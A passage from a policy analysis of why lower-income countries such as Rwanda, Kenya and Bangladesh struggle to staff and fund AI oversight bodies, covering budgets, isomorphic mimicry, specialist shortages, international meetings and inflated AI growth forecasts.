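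Zimbabwe launched its strategy only in 2026. The Lawyers Hub report found that none of the proposed bodies was operating, but a new strategy was unlikely to produce a working regulator within months. Bangladesh is at an earlier stage, with only a policy text. Chowdhury and Das describe its usual practice of staffing new regulators with officials on loan from ministries. This gets an office open quickly, but the officials may take their training with them when they return.

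### Whether Rwanda's AI office ever operated

*The National AI Policy* (2023), from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, recommends setting up a Responsible AI Office inside the ministry during the policy's first year. In June 2024, at the end of that year, Victor Muvunyi, a senior technologist at the ministry, said in an article republished by allAfrica that the ministry had established an AI office. But Chowdhury and Das wrote in April 2026 that the Responsible AI Office had yet to open.

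Later reports do not settle whether the ministry's AI Office was established. In June 2026, iAfrica described Rwanda's new National AI Agency as taking over duties from that office. CIPIT states that Rwanda has established the office, but cites the 2023 policy, which only recommends one. An OECD policy record is marked "Yes" for whether Rwanda monitors implementation, but it cites an office that "will be tasked" with doing so.

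Most likely, the ministry created a small unit that never did the whole job the policy described. Muvunyi was in a position to know whether a unit existed. But the office was supposed to monitor and evaluate the policy, and CIPIT found no published results comparing successive rounds of Rwanda's AI readiness assessment.

The New Times' *Inside the newly approved National AI Agency* reports that the ICT minister, Paula Ingabire, said the country needed an agency because AI work was spread across several institutions, with "none holding a single mandate" to drive it nationally. This is further evidence that the Responsible AI Office was not fully working, since it would otherwise have had much of that mandate.

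Even if the office had been active, it would not have been a regulator, because the policy gave it the tasks of coordinating, promoting responsible AI, monitoring progress and handling communications. The utilities regulator wrote Rwanda's ethical guidelines for AI, and the cybersecurity authority enforces data protection. Kimumwe expects this division of responsibilities, which also exists in Ethiopia, to produce conflicting priorities and power struggles. Hanyurwimfura (2026) writes in *Advancing science through the development of artificial intelligence* that Rwanda lacks clear enforcement mechanisms and the capacity to monitor compliance.

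Rwanda's cabinet approved the new agency on 8 June 2026. Within days, the Ministry of Public Service and Labour's *Minister Nkulikiyinka presents Rwanda's vision on artificial intelligence* cited the agency's "recent establishment" among the country's achievements, though it had no management team yet. President Paul Kagame appointed chief officers for operations, for delivery, and for strategy and partnerships on 27 October, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The appointments came less than five months after the approval and put Rwanda further along than any other country in the table.

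Ethics and safety is one of seven areas in the agency's mandate. But the five problems Ingabire said it should solve were slow implementation, poor access to data, too little computing power, a shortage of talent and insufficient investment. None of its three chief officers has a title that refers to safety or oversight. The agency could still set up a strong safety unit, but Rwanda has so far organised it mainly to speed up adoption.

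Staffing will be difficult whatever the agency prioritises. A Kigali software executive wrote in an allAfrica opinion piece that they needed one person who could adapt a language model to Kinyarwanda, the national language, and found only two candidates, both booked for the year. This is one anecdote, and the executive admits that their company would profit from a larger talent pool, but a safety evaluator would need similar skills. Members of parliament have also received AI training, which Ingabire called an important first step, according to Cenfri's *Members of Rwandan Parliament receive training on AI*. The training may help them question a minister or amend a bill, but it will not give the agency inspectors.

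### Copying the form of a regulator

Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock study why governments fail to carry out their own policies. Their book *Building State Capability* (2017) offers a general explanation for bodies that exist mainly on paper, which is "isomorphic mimicry", or copying the outward form of a working institution without its ability to do the job. The idea comes from biology, where some harmless snakes have the coloured bands of a venomous species, so predators avoid them.

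A government can benefit in a similar way from having an AI law, even if it doesn't enforce it. Donors, investors and voters can easily see that the law exists, but they will struggle to find out whether anybody inspects AI systems. If they reward the government for passing the law, it has less reason to pay for inspections. This doesn't require cynicism, since officials may sincerely believe that passing the law is the hard part.

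An experiment by Alberto Chong and colleagues shows how differently countries can carry out the same rule. They posted ten letters to non-existent business addresses in each of 159 countries, all of which had signed an international convention requiring post offices to return undeliverable mail. Some countries returned every letter within 90 days, and others returned none. The rule and the task were the same everywhere, so the difference came from how well each postal service worked.

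A related danger is "premature load bearing", which means giving a new organisation work it cannot yet do. Staff who cannot meet the formal requirements find ways to appear to meet them, perhaps by approving forms they have not read. Once everyone learns that the procedures are for show, the organisation becomes harder to improve than if it had started with less to do.

Bangladesh's planned compulsory impact assessments would send many technical documents to seconded officials, few of whom know machine learning. The officials could let the documents pile up, which would delay useful systems, or approve them without proper review, which would give the public false assurance. Copying an EU-style law makes either outcome more likely, because the workload it creates was designed for much larger administrations.

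A weakness of the theory is that an institution that will eventually work can look exactly like mimicry in its first year or two. Zimbabwe's bodies may be unstaffed because the government only wanted the announcement, or because recruitment takes time. A borrowed design is also weak evidence of mimicry, since many effective institutions began as copies of foreign ones.

A fairer test is whether a government appoints people, grants powers and establishes routines within a reasonable period of adopting a policy. By that test, Indonesia's ethics council looks like mimicry, or at least abandonment, and Kenya's choice of indicator would make mimicry easy. Rwanda's appointments are evidence against mimicry there. Ghana's case should be clearer after its April 2027 deadline.

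### A hypothetical: forty officials in seven bodies or one

To illustrate how the design of institutions affects a small pool of specialists, suppose a hypothetical government has forty officials qualified to work on AI safety. It can spread them over seven bodies, the number Bangladesh proposes, or put them all in one.

If the officials were split among seven bodies, five bodies would have six officials each and two would have five. Suppose each body needs three of its qualified officials to run it: a head, someone to handle budgets and audits, and someone to deal with the other six bodies. A single large body might need five people for this work. Suppose also that auditing an AI system takes a team of four, such as an engineer, a statistician, a lawyer and an expert on the sector.

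| | Seven bodies | One body |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified officials | 40 | 40 |
| Running the organisation | 21 | 5 |
| Left for safety work | 19 | 35 |
| Audit teams possible without borrowing staff | 0 | 8 |
| Pairs of bodies that may need to coordinate | 21 | 0 |

The single body has nearly twice as many people for safety work, but the difference in audit teams matters more. Each of the seven bodies has two or three working specialists, so none can carry out an audit alone. They could form four teams by pooling their staff, if their heads agreed on which body's audit to do first.

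Small teams are also more likely to lose all their specialists in the same year. If each official has a one-in-five chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others, there is about a one-in-nine chance that at least one of the seven bodies will lose all its safety specialists that year. The chance that the single body will lose all 35 is practically zero.

These results depend heavily on the overheads. If the seven bodies shared an administrative office and each body needed only one qualified person to run it, 33 officials would be free for safety work, and each body could form one audit team. Seven teams would be almost as good as eight. A government that wants several bodies can avoid much of the loss, but only if it gives up separate budgets, boards and support staff.

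Having more than one body also has advantages. A central bank knows far more about lending than a general AI office would. Separate institutions make it harder for one minister or company to control all oversight, and a body that promotes AI has a conflict of interest if it also investigates failures. These benefits may justify some duplication, but a country with forty specialists does not have the staff for much of it, and Bangladesh may have considerably fewer.

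### The limits of attention

A shortage of specialists also leaves ministers with more decisions to make themselves. Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner, in *The Politics of Attention* (2005), start from the observation that political leaders can concentrate on only a few issues at once. Governments get around this limit by delegating, so that specialised agencies can go on inspecting factories and licensing banks while the cabinet discusses a drought.

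An issue that no capable agency handles has to compete for leaders' attention. They may ignore it for years, act in a burst after a scandal or a summit, and then neglect it again. Jones and Baumgartner found signs of this pattern in the United States budget. Most yearly changes to spending programmes were tiny, a few were enormous, and moderate changes were less common than one would expect if the government adjusted smoothly to new information.

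The evidence comes mainly from a rich country with a huge bureaucracy, so applying it to Ghana or Rwanda is an inference, though it seems a plausible one. A president can launch a strategy with a day's attention, but recruiting engineers and writing inspection manuals takes years of dull decisions. Without an agency to make them, those decisions go back to a minister who has moved on to other work.

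Kenya has responded by creating a standing Cabinet committee on AI. The committee gives AI a regular place on ministers' agendas, but it also takes up more of their time, and ministers cannot test a credit-scoring model themselves.

Limited attention is only part of the explanation. Ghana's government approved a US$250 million AI computing centre in April 2026, the same month it launched its strategy. Its leaders clearly had time to make decisions about AI, and they put computing power ahead of the Responsible AI Authority.

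### The burden of international meetings

Foreign meetings take up the time of the same few people. Rwanda's 2023 policy names eleven organisations and forums through which the country should help shape responsible AI. Some of them, such as the World Bank and the German development agency GIZ, are partners or funders rather than places where countries negotiate rules. But new processes have appeared since, and by one reasonable count an East African ministry now has nine in all to follow.

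| Process | What it asks of a ministry |
|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance and scientific panel | National positions, delegates, responses to the panel's findings |
| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | A readiness assessment with national consultations |
| AI for Good, run by the UN's telecoms agency, the ITU | Attendance, and work for a new global commission |
| OECD principles and the Global Partnership on AI | Policy records and applications to take part |
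| International AI summits | Senior delegates and agreement on a declaration |
| ISO and IEC technical standards | Expert comments on long drafts |
| African Union AI strategy | National policies that fit the continental one |
| Africa AI Council, under the Smart Africa alliance | Follow-up to a 2025 declaration |
| East African Community AI declaration and strategy | Regional drafting and aligned national policies |

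Kimumwe lists several of the global instruments, and CIPIT describes the African ones. Rwanda has an additional commitment because Kagame co-chairs the ITU's 44-member commission (Umunota, *Kagame named co-chair of new UN-backed global AI commission*). The number of processes depends on which ones are counted separately, and a ministry can follow some of them by email.

Suppose, for illustration, that each process holds two meetings a year and that the ministry sends one official. For each meeting, the official spends a week travelling and attending, and another week preparing and reporting back. Nine processes would then take 36 weeks, or about four-fifths of one person's working year. This would be a small share of staff time in an office of forty, but governments tend to send people who can speak for the country and understand the technology. If only three officials can do both, the meetings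 would take more than a quarter of their time. Airfares and hotels would be an additional cost.

International agreements can be slow to take effect. Kimumwe points out that the African Union's convention on cybersecurity and personal data, adopted in 2014, took almost nine years to come into force. An official who spends a month negotiating a declaration may see no effect at home for years, but might have produced a usable complaints procedure in the same time.

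Staying away also has disadvantages. According to the Lawyers Hub report, European and North American experts dominate the committees that write AI standards, and exporters may later have to meet standards they had no part in writing. Its proposals include a regulatory dialogue between the African Union and the EU, a protocol on AI in elections and a joint research consortium. Each might increase Africa's influence but would also need people to attend.

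### Kenya and the network of AI safety institutes

Unlike its neighbours, Kenya also belongs to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, through which public bodies that test advanced AI compare their methods. It became a founding member in November 2024, alongside Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

In December 2025 the group renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name dropped the word "safety", which Britain and the United States had already removed from the names of their own institutes. The network kept the same ten members, and Kenya was the only one from Africa.

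Kenya joined four months before its strategy promised a national institute, and it still had no institute in July 2026. Its membership therefore shows that other governments wanted Kenya to take part, but not that Kenya can test advanced models on its own.

Membership can still be useful. In 2025, members of the network tested how well AI safeguards worked in ten languages, including Kiswahili, which is spoken across East Africa. A small ministry could hardly have organised tests on that scale alone. The benefit to Kenyans depends on whether someone in Nairobi has the time and training to read the results, check them against the AI systems used locally and pass them to a regulator that can act on them.

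## Budgets, electricity and connectivity

Kenya's ICT ministry told members of parliament that the 2026/27 national budget contains no specific funding for developing, regulating or implementing AI, according to The Standard's *AI budget gap raises election preparedness fears*. That leaves no dedicated money to pay staff in Nairobi to read AI test results. The ministry said it would approach the Treasury and development partners.

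Kenya published a cost estimate for its AI strategy, but the government still has to put the money in a budget and parliament has to approve it. Kimumwe found that most African countries with an AI strategy or policy, unlike Kenya, do not give an estimate. Rwanda also estimated the cost of its policy and, like Kenya, has struggled to find the money.

### Kenya's KSh 152 billion estimate

Kimani (2025), in *Kenya launches National AI strategy with Ksh.152B implementation budget*, reported that Kenya's government needed at least KSh 152 billion by 2030 to implement its national AI strategy, half of it for digital infrastructure. Njaaga (2026), in *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*, put the total at about US$1.18 billion.

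The strategy would cost KSh 30.4 billion a year if spread evenly over five years. Kenya's entire ICT allocation for 2026/27 is KSh 8.6 billion, which would cover less than a third of that annual cost even if the ministry spent it all on the strategy. *Budget 2026* (2026), a report from the state broadcaster KBC, itemises most of the allocation.

| Item in Kenya's 2026/27 ICT allocation | KSh million | Share |
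|---|---|---|
| Digital Economy Acceleration Project (broadband, digital skills, online services) | 4,300 | 50% |
| Maintaining and repairing the national fibre backbone | 1,300 | 15% |
| Connections to the counties | 528 | 6% |
| Maintaining other ICT infrastructure | 455 | 5% |
| Digital hubs | 400 | 5% |
| Cybersecurity | 382 | 4% |
| Shared government services | 309 | 4% |
| Remainder | about 930 | 11% |

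In *Budget Highlights The Mwananchi Guide for the FY 2026/27 Budget*, Kenya's National Treasury allocates KSh 386.1 billion to the president's priority agenda, which covers farming, small businesses, housing, health care and the digital economy. The ICT allocation equals just over 2% of that amount.

The KSh 152 billion figure is an estimate, but CIPIT's *Kenya’s Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan* described it as money the government had already allocated and as a sign of strong financial commitment. The ministry's later statement to parliament contradicts this. News coverage probably encouraged the mistake, since Kimani's headline called the figure an "implementation budget".

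The strategy does not show how much of the KSh 152 billion would go to safety. The Government of Kenya listed projects, expected outcomes and indicators for each theme, but no costs. Safety standards, safety audits and the planned risk and safety institute all come under governance. The infrastructure theme includes nationwide broadband, three data centres and a semiconductor factory within five years. It also includes systems for detecting AI-related cyber threats, so some of the infrastructure half of the budget would pay for protection.

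Kenya's draft national AI policy, which the ministry has opened for public comment, proposes a Kenya AI Safety Institute to test models, deliberately attack them to find weaknesses, and track incidents, according to Techpoint Africa's *Kenya’s draft AI policy is open for public feedback*. The draft also proposes tax relief on specialised chips and a programme to give researchers and start-ups access to computing power. Techpoint Africa judges that the draft focuses more on infrastructure and domestic capability than on the usual worries about AI.

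Kenya may still spend money on AI safety without a dedicated budget line. The ministry says it is working with the electoral commission, the Communications Authority and the police to detect doctored videos before the 2027 election, and those bodies have their own budgets. AI adoption is also going ahead without a dedicated line. The tax authority has a chatbot, and the health ministry uses AI to look for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. But although a health ministry has an obvious reason to buy a tool that reads X-rays, no existing ministry has as clear a reason to pay for independent checks on all such tools.

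### Rwanda's US$76.5 million policy

Rwanda's AI policy needed US$76.5 million over five years, The New Times reported in May 2023, shortly after Cabinet approved the policy. The government had by then funded or budgeted for US$1.2 million of this, or 1.6%.

The clearest addition since then has come from the Gates Foundation. *Key projects as Rwanda’s AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn* (The New Times, 2025) reports that the foundation promised US$7.5 million over three years for an AI Scaling Hub and had raised this to US$17.5 million by October 2025. *Rwanda Launches Dedicated AI Agency to Drive Investment and Innovation* (Njoya, 2026) gives a figure of about US$17 million.

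If all the hub's money counted towards the policy, Rwanda would have found roughly a quarter of the funding it needed. The real share is probably lower, because the hub has its own projects. Its five flagships are remote medical consultations, forecasts of demand for medicines, ultrasound scans for pregnant women, advice for farmers and automatic marking of schoolwork. The hub is also supposed to give guidance on policy and regulation, but none of the flagships is an oversight project.

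Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation divided its AI policy into six priority areas. It labelled skills, infrastructure and data "enablers", and adoption by government and by business "accelerators". Only the sixth area, practical ethical guidelines, is labelled a "safeguard". The public summary leaves the budget for each area to the full implementation plan, so it does not show what share the ethical guidelines would receive.

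The policy gives safety slightly more attention than its one area out of six suggests. Its data measures include a recommendation to strengthen regulators' ability to understand AI, and its infrastructure plan includes compliance audits of cloud providers. Still, most of the activities it lists concern training, computing, data and adoption.

Rwanda could probably afford much more of the policy if it chose to. The average annual cost of US$15.3 million is about 0.3% of the revised national budget for 2025/26, which MINECOFIN, the finance ministry, put at Frw 6,952 billion in *Revised FY 2025/26 Budget Increases Investment in National Projects* (2026). The 2026/27 budget allocates Frw 474.2 billion to the new Kigali airport, according to PwC Rwanda's *National Budget Bulletin 2026/27* (2026). That is more than four times the cost of the whole five-year AI policy. The airport may well be a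 good investment, but a government that can spend this much on one project has some choice over what it funds.

AI can reach the public long before a government pays for oversight. When Rwanda approved its policy, nurses at the call centre of Babyl, a digital health company, were already using an AI tool to decide how urgently patients needed care. The New Times reported that Babyl had more than 2.6 million registered patients. Its British parent, Babylon, collapsed later that year. Although a small oversight office could not have saved the company, it could have asked in advance what would happen to the patients and their records.

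### Ethiopia's AI institute

Ethiopia, also a lower-income country, set up what is now the Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute in 2020 and runs it as a permanent federal body with its own researchers and engineers. The government therefore already pays the kind of recurring costs that a safety institute would have.

The money mainly funds research and products. The institute has worked on software that helps doctors read medical scans and on speech and translation tools for Ethiopian languages. Kimumwe notes that Ethiopia's policy also makes the institute responsible for coordinating implementation, developing standards and building skills. The work on standards could become a basis for safety testing. People who build a medical tool are better placed than most to know how it can fail, but the institute would be testing its own products.

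Ethiopia maintains a technical AI body, which weakens the argument that poor countries cannot. The country's leaders decided that the body should mostly build things.

### What else governments have to pay for

AI safety competes with large unmet needs, including electricity. About 666 million people had no electricity in 2023, some 565 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the annual progress report by the World Bank, the International Energy Agency and their partners. In Papua New Guinea, a lower-middle-income country, around a fifth of people have electricity.

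The ITU estimated that 23% of people in low-income countries were online in 2025, compared with 94% in high-income countries. Kenya's AI strategy says the country had 22.7 million internet users in March 2024, about 41% of the population. It also lists unreliable networks and interruptions to electricity and water among the obstacles to using AI.

Debt payments use up much of the money that might pay for these services. UN Trade and Development calculated in 2025 that 3.4 billion people live in countries that spend more on interest than on health or education. Kenya's 2025/26 budget set aside about KSh 1.1 trillion for interest, compared with roughly KSh 700 billion for education and KSh 138 billion for health. The health figure leaves out much public health spending because county governments run most public clinics and hospitals. At the 2025/26 rate, the 2026/27 ICT allocation would cover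 less than three days' interest.

Foreign aid is also shrinking. It fell by about 9% in real terms in 2024, and in mid-2025 the OECD forecast a further fall of 9–17% for that year, with a steeper drop of 16–28% in direct aid to sub-Saharan Africa. The United States, until then the largest donor, closed its aid agency in July 2025.

Shrinking donor budgets are a serious problem for a ministry that hopes development partners will pay for its AI strategy. Kenya's strategy states that the country's AI sector relies heavily on international organisations and private companies, and German, EU, Canadian and British agencies supported the writing of the strategy. A donor with a smaller budget may have to choose between an AI testing laboratory and a programme that supplies HIV drugs, and few people would want it to choose the laboratory.

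### Electricity before AI

Tony Elumelu, a Nigerian banker and investor, has argued that Africa should not be discussing AI before it has electricity. Many people in Nigeria, a lower-middle-income country, would sympathise, since even homes and businesses with a grid connection often depend on generators. Elumelu may be right, but he also has a commercial interest in this priority because he chairs a group that owns power stations.

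AI's contribution to growth depends on electricity and connectivity. A clinic without power cannot run a diagnostic tool, and a farmer who cannot charge a phone will not get much from a chatbot. If a finance minister has to choose between connecting villages and building an AI computing centre, there is a strong case for connecting the villages.

The argument is weaker when applied to AI safety, because AI systems already make decisions that sometimes affect people without electricity. A ministry can use software to remove a household from a welfare list even if nobody in the household has ever been online. If the removal was a mistake, someone in a village without power may also find it harder to discover it or complain about it.

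Access to electricity does not seem to lead to AI oversight, either. Bangladesh has connected nearly all its people to electricity, yet has none of the seven AI bodies it has proposed. Bolivia (lower-middle-income) also has almost universal access but hardly any AI policy. These cases suggest that a country waiting for full electrification could reach it and still have no AI regulator, though they do not prove that electricity is irrelevant.

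Governments are not following Elumelu's advice. Following it literally would mean postponing data centres and chip factories as well as safety institutes, but Kenya plans all three while acknowledging that its power supply is unreliable. A safety office would also take very little from electrification, because it mostly needs a few lawyers and computer scientists, while electrification needs engineers, land and billions of dollars.

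### Why a fibre network is easier to finance than a regulator

Kenya's ICT allocation fell from KSh 16.3 billion in 2024/25 to KSh 12.7 billion in 2025/26, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *Sh12.7bn allocated to digital superhighway as Treasury trims ICT budget in 2025/26*. Mwanaspoti's *ICT allocation drops to Sh8.6 billion in Budget* reports that the latest budget cut it to KSh 8.6 billion but raised funding for the World Bank-backed Digital Economy Acceleration Project from KSh 3.7 billion to KSh 4.3 billion.

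| KSh billion | 2025/26 | 2026/27 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank-backed project | 3.7 | 4.3 | +16% |
| Everything else in the ICT allocation | 9.0 | 4.3 | −52% |
| Total | 12.7 | 8.6 | −32% |

The comparison is rough because the two budgets may not group their items in the same way, but the part backed by a foreign lender grew while the rest fell by about half. A new regulator would have had to draw its funding from the part that shrank.

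Lenders like projects with a fixed cost, a completion date and a visible result. A fibre network has all three, and it can sell capacity to telephone companies, which helps the government repay the loan. An AI regulator would have no such income at first, unless the law let it charge fees, as many telecoms regulators do.

A regulator's small size can also make it harder to get a development loan. Preparing a loan takes months of legal, financial and environmental work, whether it is for US$2 million or US$200 million, so a development bank is unlikely to prepare one for an office of a dozen people. The bank may include the office as a minor component of a larger digital project, but the office then depends on managers who will mostly be judged on broadband.

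Politicians have similar incentives. A minister can open a digital hub, count the kilometres of new cable and tell voters which counties are online. But if an inspector stops a bank from using a faulty credit-scoring system, the people who would have lost their loans never find out. Growth plans also come with forecasts. Rwanda's government predicted that the country's AI sector could be worth US$589 million within five years, but nobody has produced a comparable figure for the harm a regulator would prevent.

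Salaries are perhaps the biggest difficulty. A lender may pay for consultants, training and sometimes a few posts, but only until the project ends. After that, the government has to pay the staff's salaries and pensions. Finance ministries under pressure to reduce debt often freeze hiring, and the International Monetary Fund frequently asks borrowing governments to limit their wage bills. Specialist posts can be especially hard to approve if they pay more than senior civil servants earn.

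Infrastructure has recurring costs too. Kenya will spend nearly KSh 1.8 billion in 2026/27 maintaining its fibre backbone and other ICT infrastructure, about a fifth of the whole allocation. But ministries and businesses notice a backbone failure the same day, because they lose their connections, while an unfilled inspector's post may cause no visible trouble for years.

The budget process adds to this disadvantage. The Kenyan Treasury sets spending ceilings, and ministries compete for money within them. Officials usually start from last year's figures, then cover existing staff, signed contracts and the government's contribution to projects with foreign lenders. A body that exists only in a policy document has no staff to prepare its bid and no previous budget to defend. This may partly explain why the offices that never opened in Kenya and elsewhere lack money.

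### The cost of a small safety unit

Suppose Kenya set up a unit of twelve specialists, each earning KSh 500,000 a month. Their salaries would come to KSh 72 million a year. Doubling that to pay for offices, travel, computing and legal advice gives KSh 144 million, or about US$1.1 million.

| Compared with | Annual amount | Cost of the unit as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya's cybersecurity line | KSh 382 million | 38% |
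| Kenya's digital hubs | KSh 400 million | 36% |
| Kenya's ICT allocation | KSh 8.6 billion | 1.7% |
| Average yearly cost of Kenya's AI strategy | KSh 30.4 billion | 0.5% |
| Average yearly cost of Rwanda's AI policy | US$15.3 million | 7% |

Such a unit could not test closed frontier models, and it would struggle to cover even deployment risks. But it could keep a list of the AI systems that ministries use, run a complaints desk and carry out a few audits a year. The US$1.2 million that Rwanda had already found in 2023 would have paid for a similar unit for about a year.

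A finance official could fairly reply that low cost would also justify hundreds of other worthwhile small offices that have no money. Rural clinics could also do a lot with KSh 144 million. Showing that a safety unit is cheap is therefore not enough, and it is more useful to ask whether the government found money for other small digital items in the same year.

Kenya gave cybersecurity a separate budget line, worth KSh 382 million, for the first time in 2026/27, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *Cybersecurity gets standalone funding in digital superhighway budget*. Cybersecurity had previously shared lines with infrastructure and government systems, so part of the money may be existing funding relabelled. Even so, the Treasury created a line for a protective function in a year when it cut the ICT allocation by about a third. It also allocated KSh 400 million to establish digital hubs.

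This is fairly strong evidence that a shortage of money alone cannot explain why Kenya has no AI safety unit. It does not show that Kenyan officials considered one and rejected it. They may never have received a proper proposal, or may have doubted they could recruit twelve qualified people at a salary the government could afford. Cybersecurity also has the advantage that ministers have seen government websites go down.

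Rwanda's experience fits the same pattern but is weaker evidence. New money went mainly to applications in health, farming and schools. However, the Gates Foundation gave it for that purpose, so Rwanda may not have been free to spend it on oversight.

Limited budgets are a much more convincing explanation for larger projects. Kenya cannot pay for data centres, national broadband and a chip factory out of an ICT allocation of KSh 8.6 billion. It also could not easily afford a laboratory for evaluating the most advanced models, which would need its own computing cluster and staff who could otherwise work for the companies that build those models.

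Kenya's 2027/28 budget should be a better test. The ministry planned to send its draft policy to Cabinet by December 2026 and start work on an AI bill in January 2027, so the Treasury will have received a specific proposal for a safety institute. The ministry could also start with a small unit, which would not need a new law. If the budget again funds hubs and cybersecurity but not AI safety, it will be hard to blame a lack of money.

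## Growth plans and the outsiders who help write AI policy

Governments that pay for digital hubs before safety units usually base this choice on a theory of growth. Iluobe and Selvan call it the "catch-up imperative", which holds that poor countries started behind, that AI offers them a way to catch up, and that delay will leave them further back. The same fear appears in Nigeria's draft strategy, the Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024). It describes AI as a "developmental equaliser" but warns that countries with good AI strategies may pull so far ahead that others can never catch up.

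### Leapfrogging, hubs and investors

"Leapfrogging" means skipping a stage of development that richer countries went through. The usual example is mobile phones, which reached millions of African households that had never had a landline. Nigeria's draft compares AI with their spread, and Iluobe and Selvan accept there is some evidence of leapfrogging with AI in health care, farming and finance.

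Mobile masts made copper telephone lines unnecessary, but an AI system still needs electricity, a connection and usable records. AI comes closer to leapfrogging when it replaces scarce professionals, for example by helping a midwife read an ultrasound scan in a district with no radiologist. But a radiologist has a degree, a licence and a professional body that can investigate complaints. A country that uses AI instead loses those checks unless somebody builds a replacement.

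In defence of rapid adoption, a policy brief for T20 Brasil, the group of think tanks that advised the G20 during Brazil's presidency, argues that developing countries may have less to fear from misuse of AI than from "missed use". If a clinic never gets software that detects tuberculosis, some patients will die of the disease, and nobody will record their deaths as an AI incident. This is a good reason to adopt useful medical tools quickly, but it has little bearing on police cameras or software that removes people from welfare lists.

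Several countries also want to be the region's AI hub. Rwanda aims to be Africa's centre of excellence in AI, and Ethiopia has a similar aim. Nigeria's draft describes an opportunity to lead the continent, and Kenya wants to be a leading technology hub. Most will not succeed, since investors and conferences tend to gather in a few places.

In April 2025 the consultancy Yorktown Solutions filed a newspaper article with the US Justice Department as material it was distributing for the Rwanda Development Board, the state investment agency. *Rwanda signs $7.5m deal with Gates Foundation to launch AI hub* (Sugira, 2025) covered a new AI adoption project, which is easier to advertise in Washington than a new complaints desk would be.

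Competition to become an AI hub could push governments towards weak rules, but a country can also compete on reliability. The World Economic Forum says Rwanda aims to become Africa's leading hub for "trustworthy and scalable" AI. Chowdhury and Das cite research that found that Rwanda genuinely protects its data.

There is better evidence that governments worry about driving companies away. According to the T20 Brasil brief, Kenyan legislators once considered a bill that would have made AI companies buy an expensive licence before releasing a model. Local start-ups objected that the licence would hold back home-grown AI, and the brief adds that large American companies would benefit from such a barrier. LaForge (2024) argues more broadly in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* that licensing schemes and heavy reporting duties could slow AI adoption in Nairobi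 or Brasília.

Foreign companies and governments can add to the pressure. Brazil (upper-middle-income) removed content recommendation systems from the high-risk category of its AI bill in 2025 after lobbying by OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Google, according to Pan African Review. The United States threatened to withdraw trade preferences worth US$2.38 billion from South Africa, also upper-middle-income, over a copyright bill that included fair-use rules modelled on American law, according to Just Security's *Africa's AI Strategies Cannot Say No*. Both countries have more bargaining power than Ghana or Rwanda, so a smaller government has some reason to be cautious.

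### How the trillion-dollar forecasts work

If a minister believes a forecast that AI will add US$1.5 trillion to Africa's economy by 2030, a two-year delay to consult on safety rules will look very expensive.

Vera Songwe, a former head of the UN Economic Commission for Africa, argued that Africa could gain US$1.5 trillion by capturing 10% of an AI market worth US$15.7 trillion in 2030, according to *Microsoft Believes AI Can Truly Inject $1.5 trillion into Africa's Economy* (Oluka, 2024). Microsoft then repeated the figure, as did a Google director in Ecofin Agency's *AI Could Add $1.5 Trillion to Africa's GDP by 2030* (2024). People often repeat the figure without the 10% condition, although SAP's *AI projected to add $1.5 trillion in Africa by 2030* (2025) kept it.

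Both parts of the calculation are doubtful. The US$15.7 trillion is a 2017 estimate by the accounting firm PwC of how much AI could add to the world's output, not the size of a market. Of this, US$6.6 trillion would come from higher productivity and US$9.1 trillion from consumption, according to United Nations University's *AI Is Here to Stay*. The estimate predates today's AI systems, so the true total could well be higher.

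The 10% share is the bigger problem, because Africa produces only about 3% of world output. BCG's *Scaling Up Africa's AI Future* projects that 10% of the gains will reach the entire Global South. Songwe assigns all of that 10% to Africa.

Some organisations have also given the wrong percentage. UNECA's *Artificial Intelligence in Africa* equates US$1.5 trillion with 5.6% of the continent's GDP, while a Microsoft official quoted in Leadership's *How Africa Can Tap Into $15.7trn AI Global Market* equates US$1.2 trillion with the same share. If US$1.2 trillion were 5.6% of Africa's GDP, the total would be over US$21 trillion, several times its real size. The mistake probably comes from PwC's original table, where US$1.2 trillion and 5.6% describe a group that also includes Oceania and much of Asia.

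The African Development Bank's *Africa's AI Productivity Gain* (2025) gives a more careful forecast. It projects that Africa's GDP will reach US$4.23 trillion by 2035 on current trends, and US$5.23 trillion if AI adoption goes well. The extra US$1 trillion is based on Africa capturing 4% of the global gain from AI. If pilot projects fail to spread, the share falls to 1% and the benefit to about US$250 billion.

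| Forecast | Gain for Africa | Compared with the bank's 2035 baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Songwe, 10% of the global gain | US$1.5 trillion by 2030 | 35% |
| African Development Bank, 4% | US$1 trillion by 2035 | 24% |
| African Development Bank, 1% | US$250 billion by 2035 | 6% |
| PwC's newer estimate, best case | about US$210 billion over a decade | 4.9% |
| Public First, for Google | just over US$30 billion over ten years | 0.7% |

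The PwC row applies the percentage reported by IT-Online to the bank's baseline. The last row comes from Akintaro (2024), *AI could boost Africa's economy by over $30 billion in 10 years*. The comparison is rough because the periods and methods differ, but the largest figure is about fifty times the smallest. PwC's best case is below the development bank's disappointing case. Google's director quoted US$1.5 trillion only a month after the much lower estimate that Google had commissioned.

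The bank's forecast is also a poor argument for postponing safety, because the gains it projects depend partly on oversight. "Trust" is one of its five conditions for success, along with data, computing power, skills and capital. Its milestones for 2030 include 20 countries with AI laws that auditors can apply and public registers of algorithms. The bank also asks donors to pay to train 1,000 AI risk supervisors. PwC's newer estimate also depends on responsible deployment and clear governance.

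### Whether safety and innovation are rivals

Wiaterek and Perlo (2025) call the trade-off between AI safety and innovation a "false dichotomy" in *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries*, a short paper for the AIES conference on AI ethics. They argue that trained staff and safety laws prepare a country to develop an AI industry, that people use technology they trust, and that a country with its own safety priorities depends less on foreign companies. They recommend pooling scientists through regional bodies and testing models in local languages, rather than copying the work of richer countries.

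*AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025), a longer version written for the Brookings Institution, contains the historical cases. The most dramatic is the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which the World Bank long classed as a lower-middle-income country. The plant cost more than US$2 billion and never produced commercial power. Wiaterek and colleagues present it as an example of what happens when a country imports technology without attending to local risks, but they do not explain why it failed.

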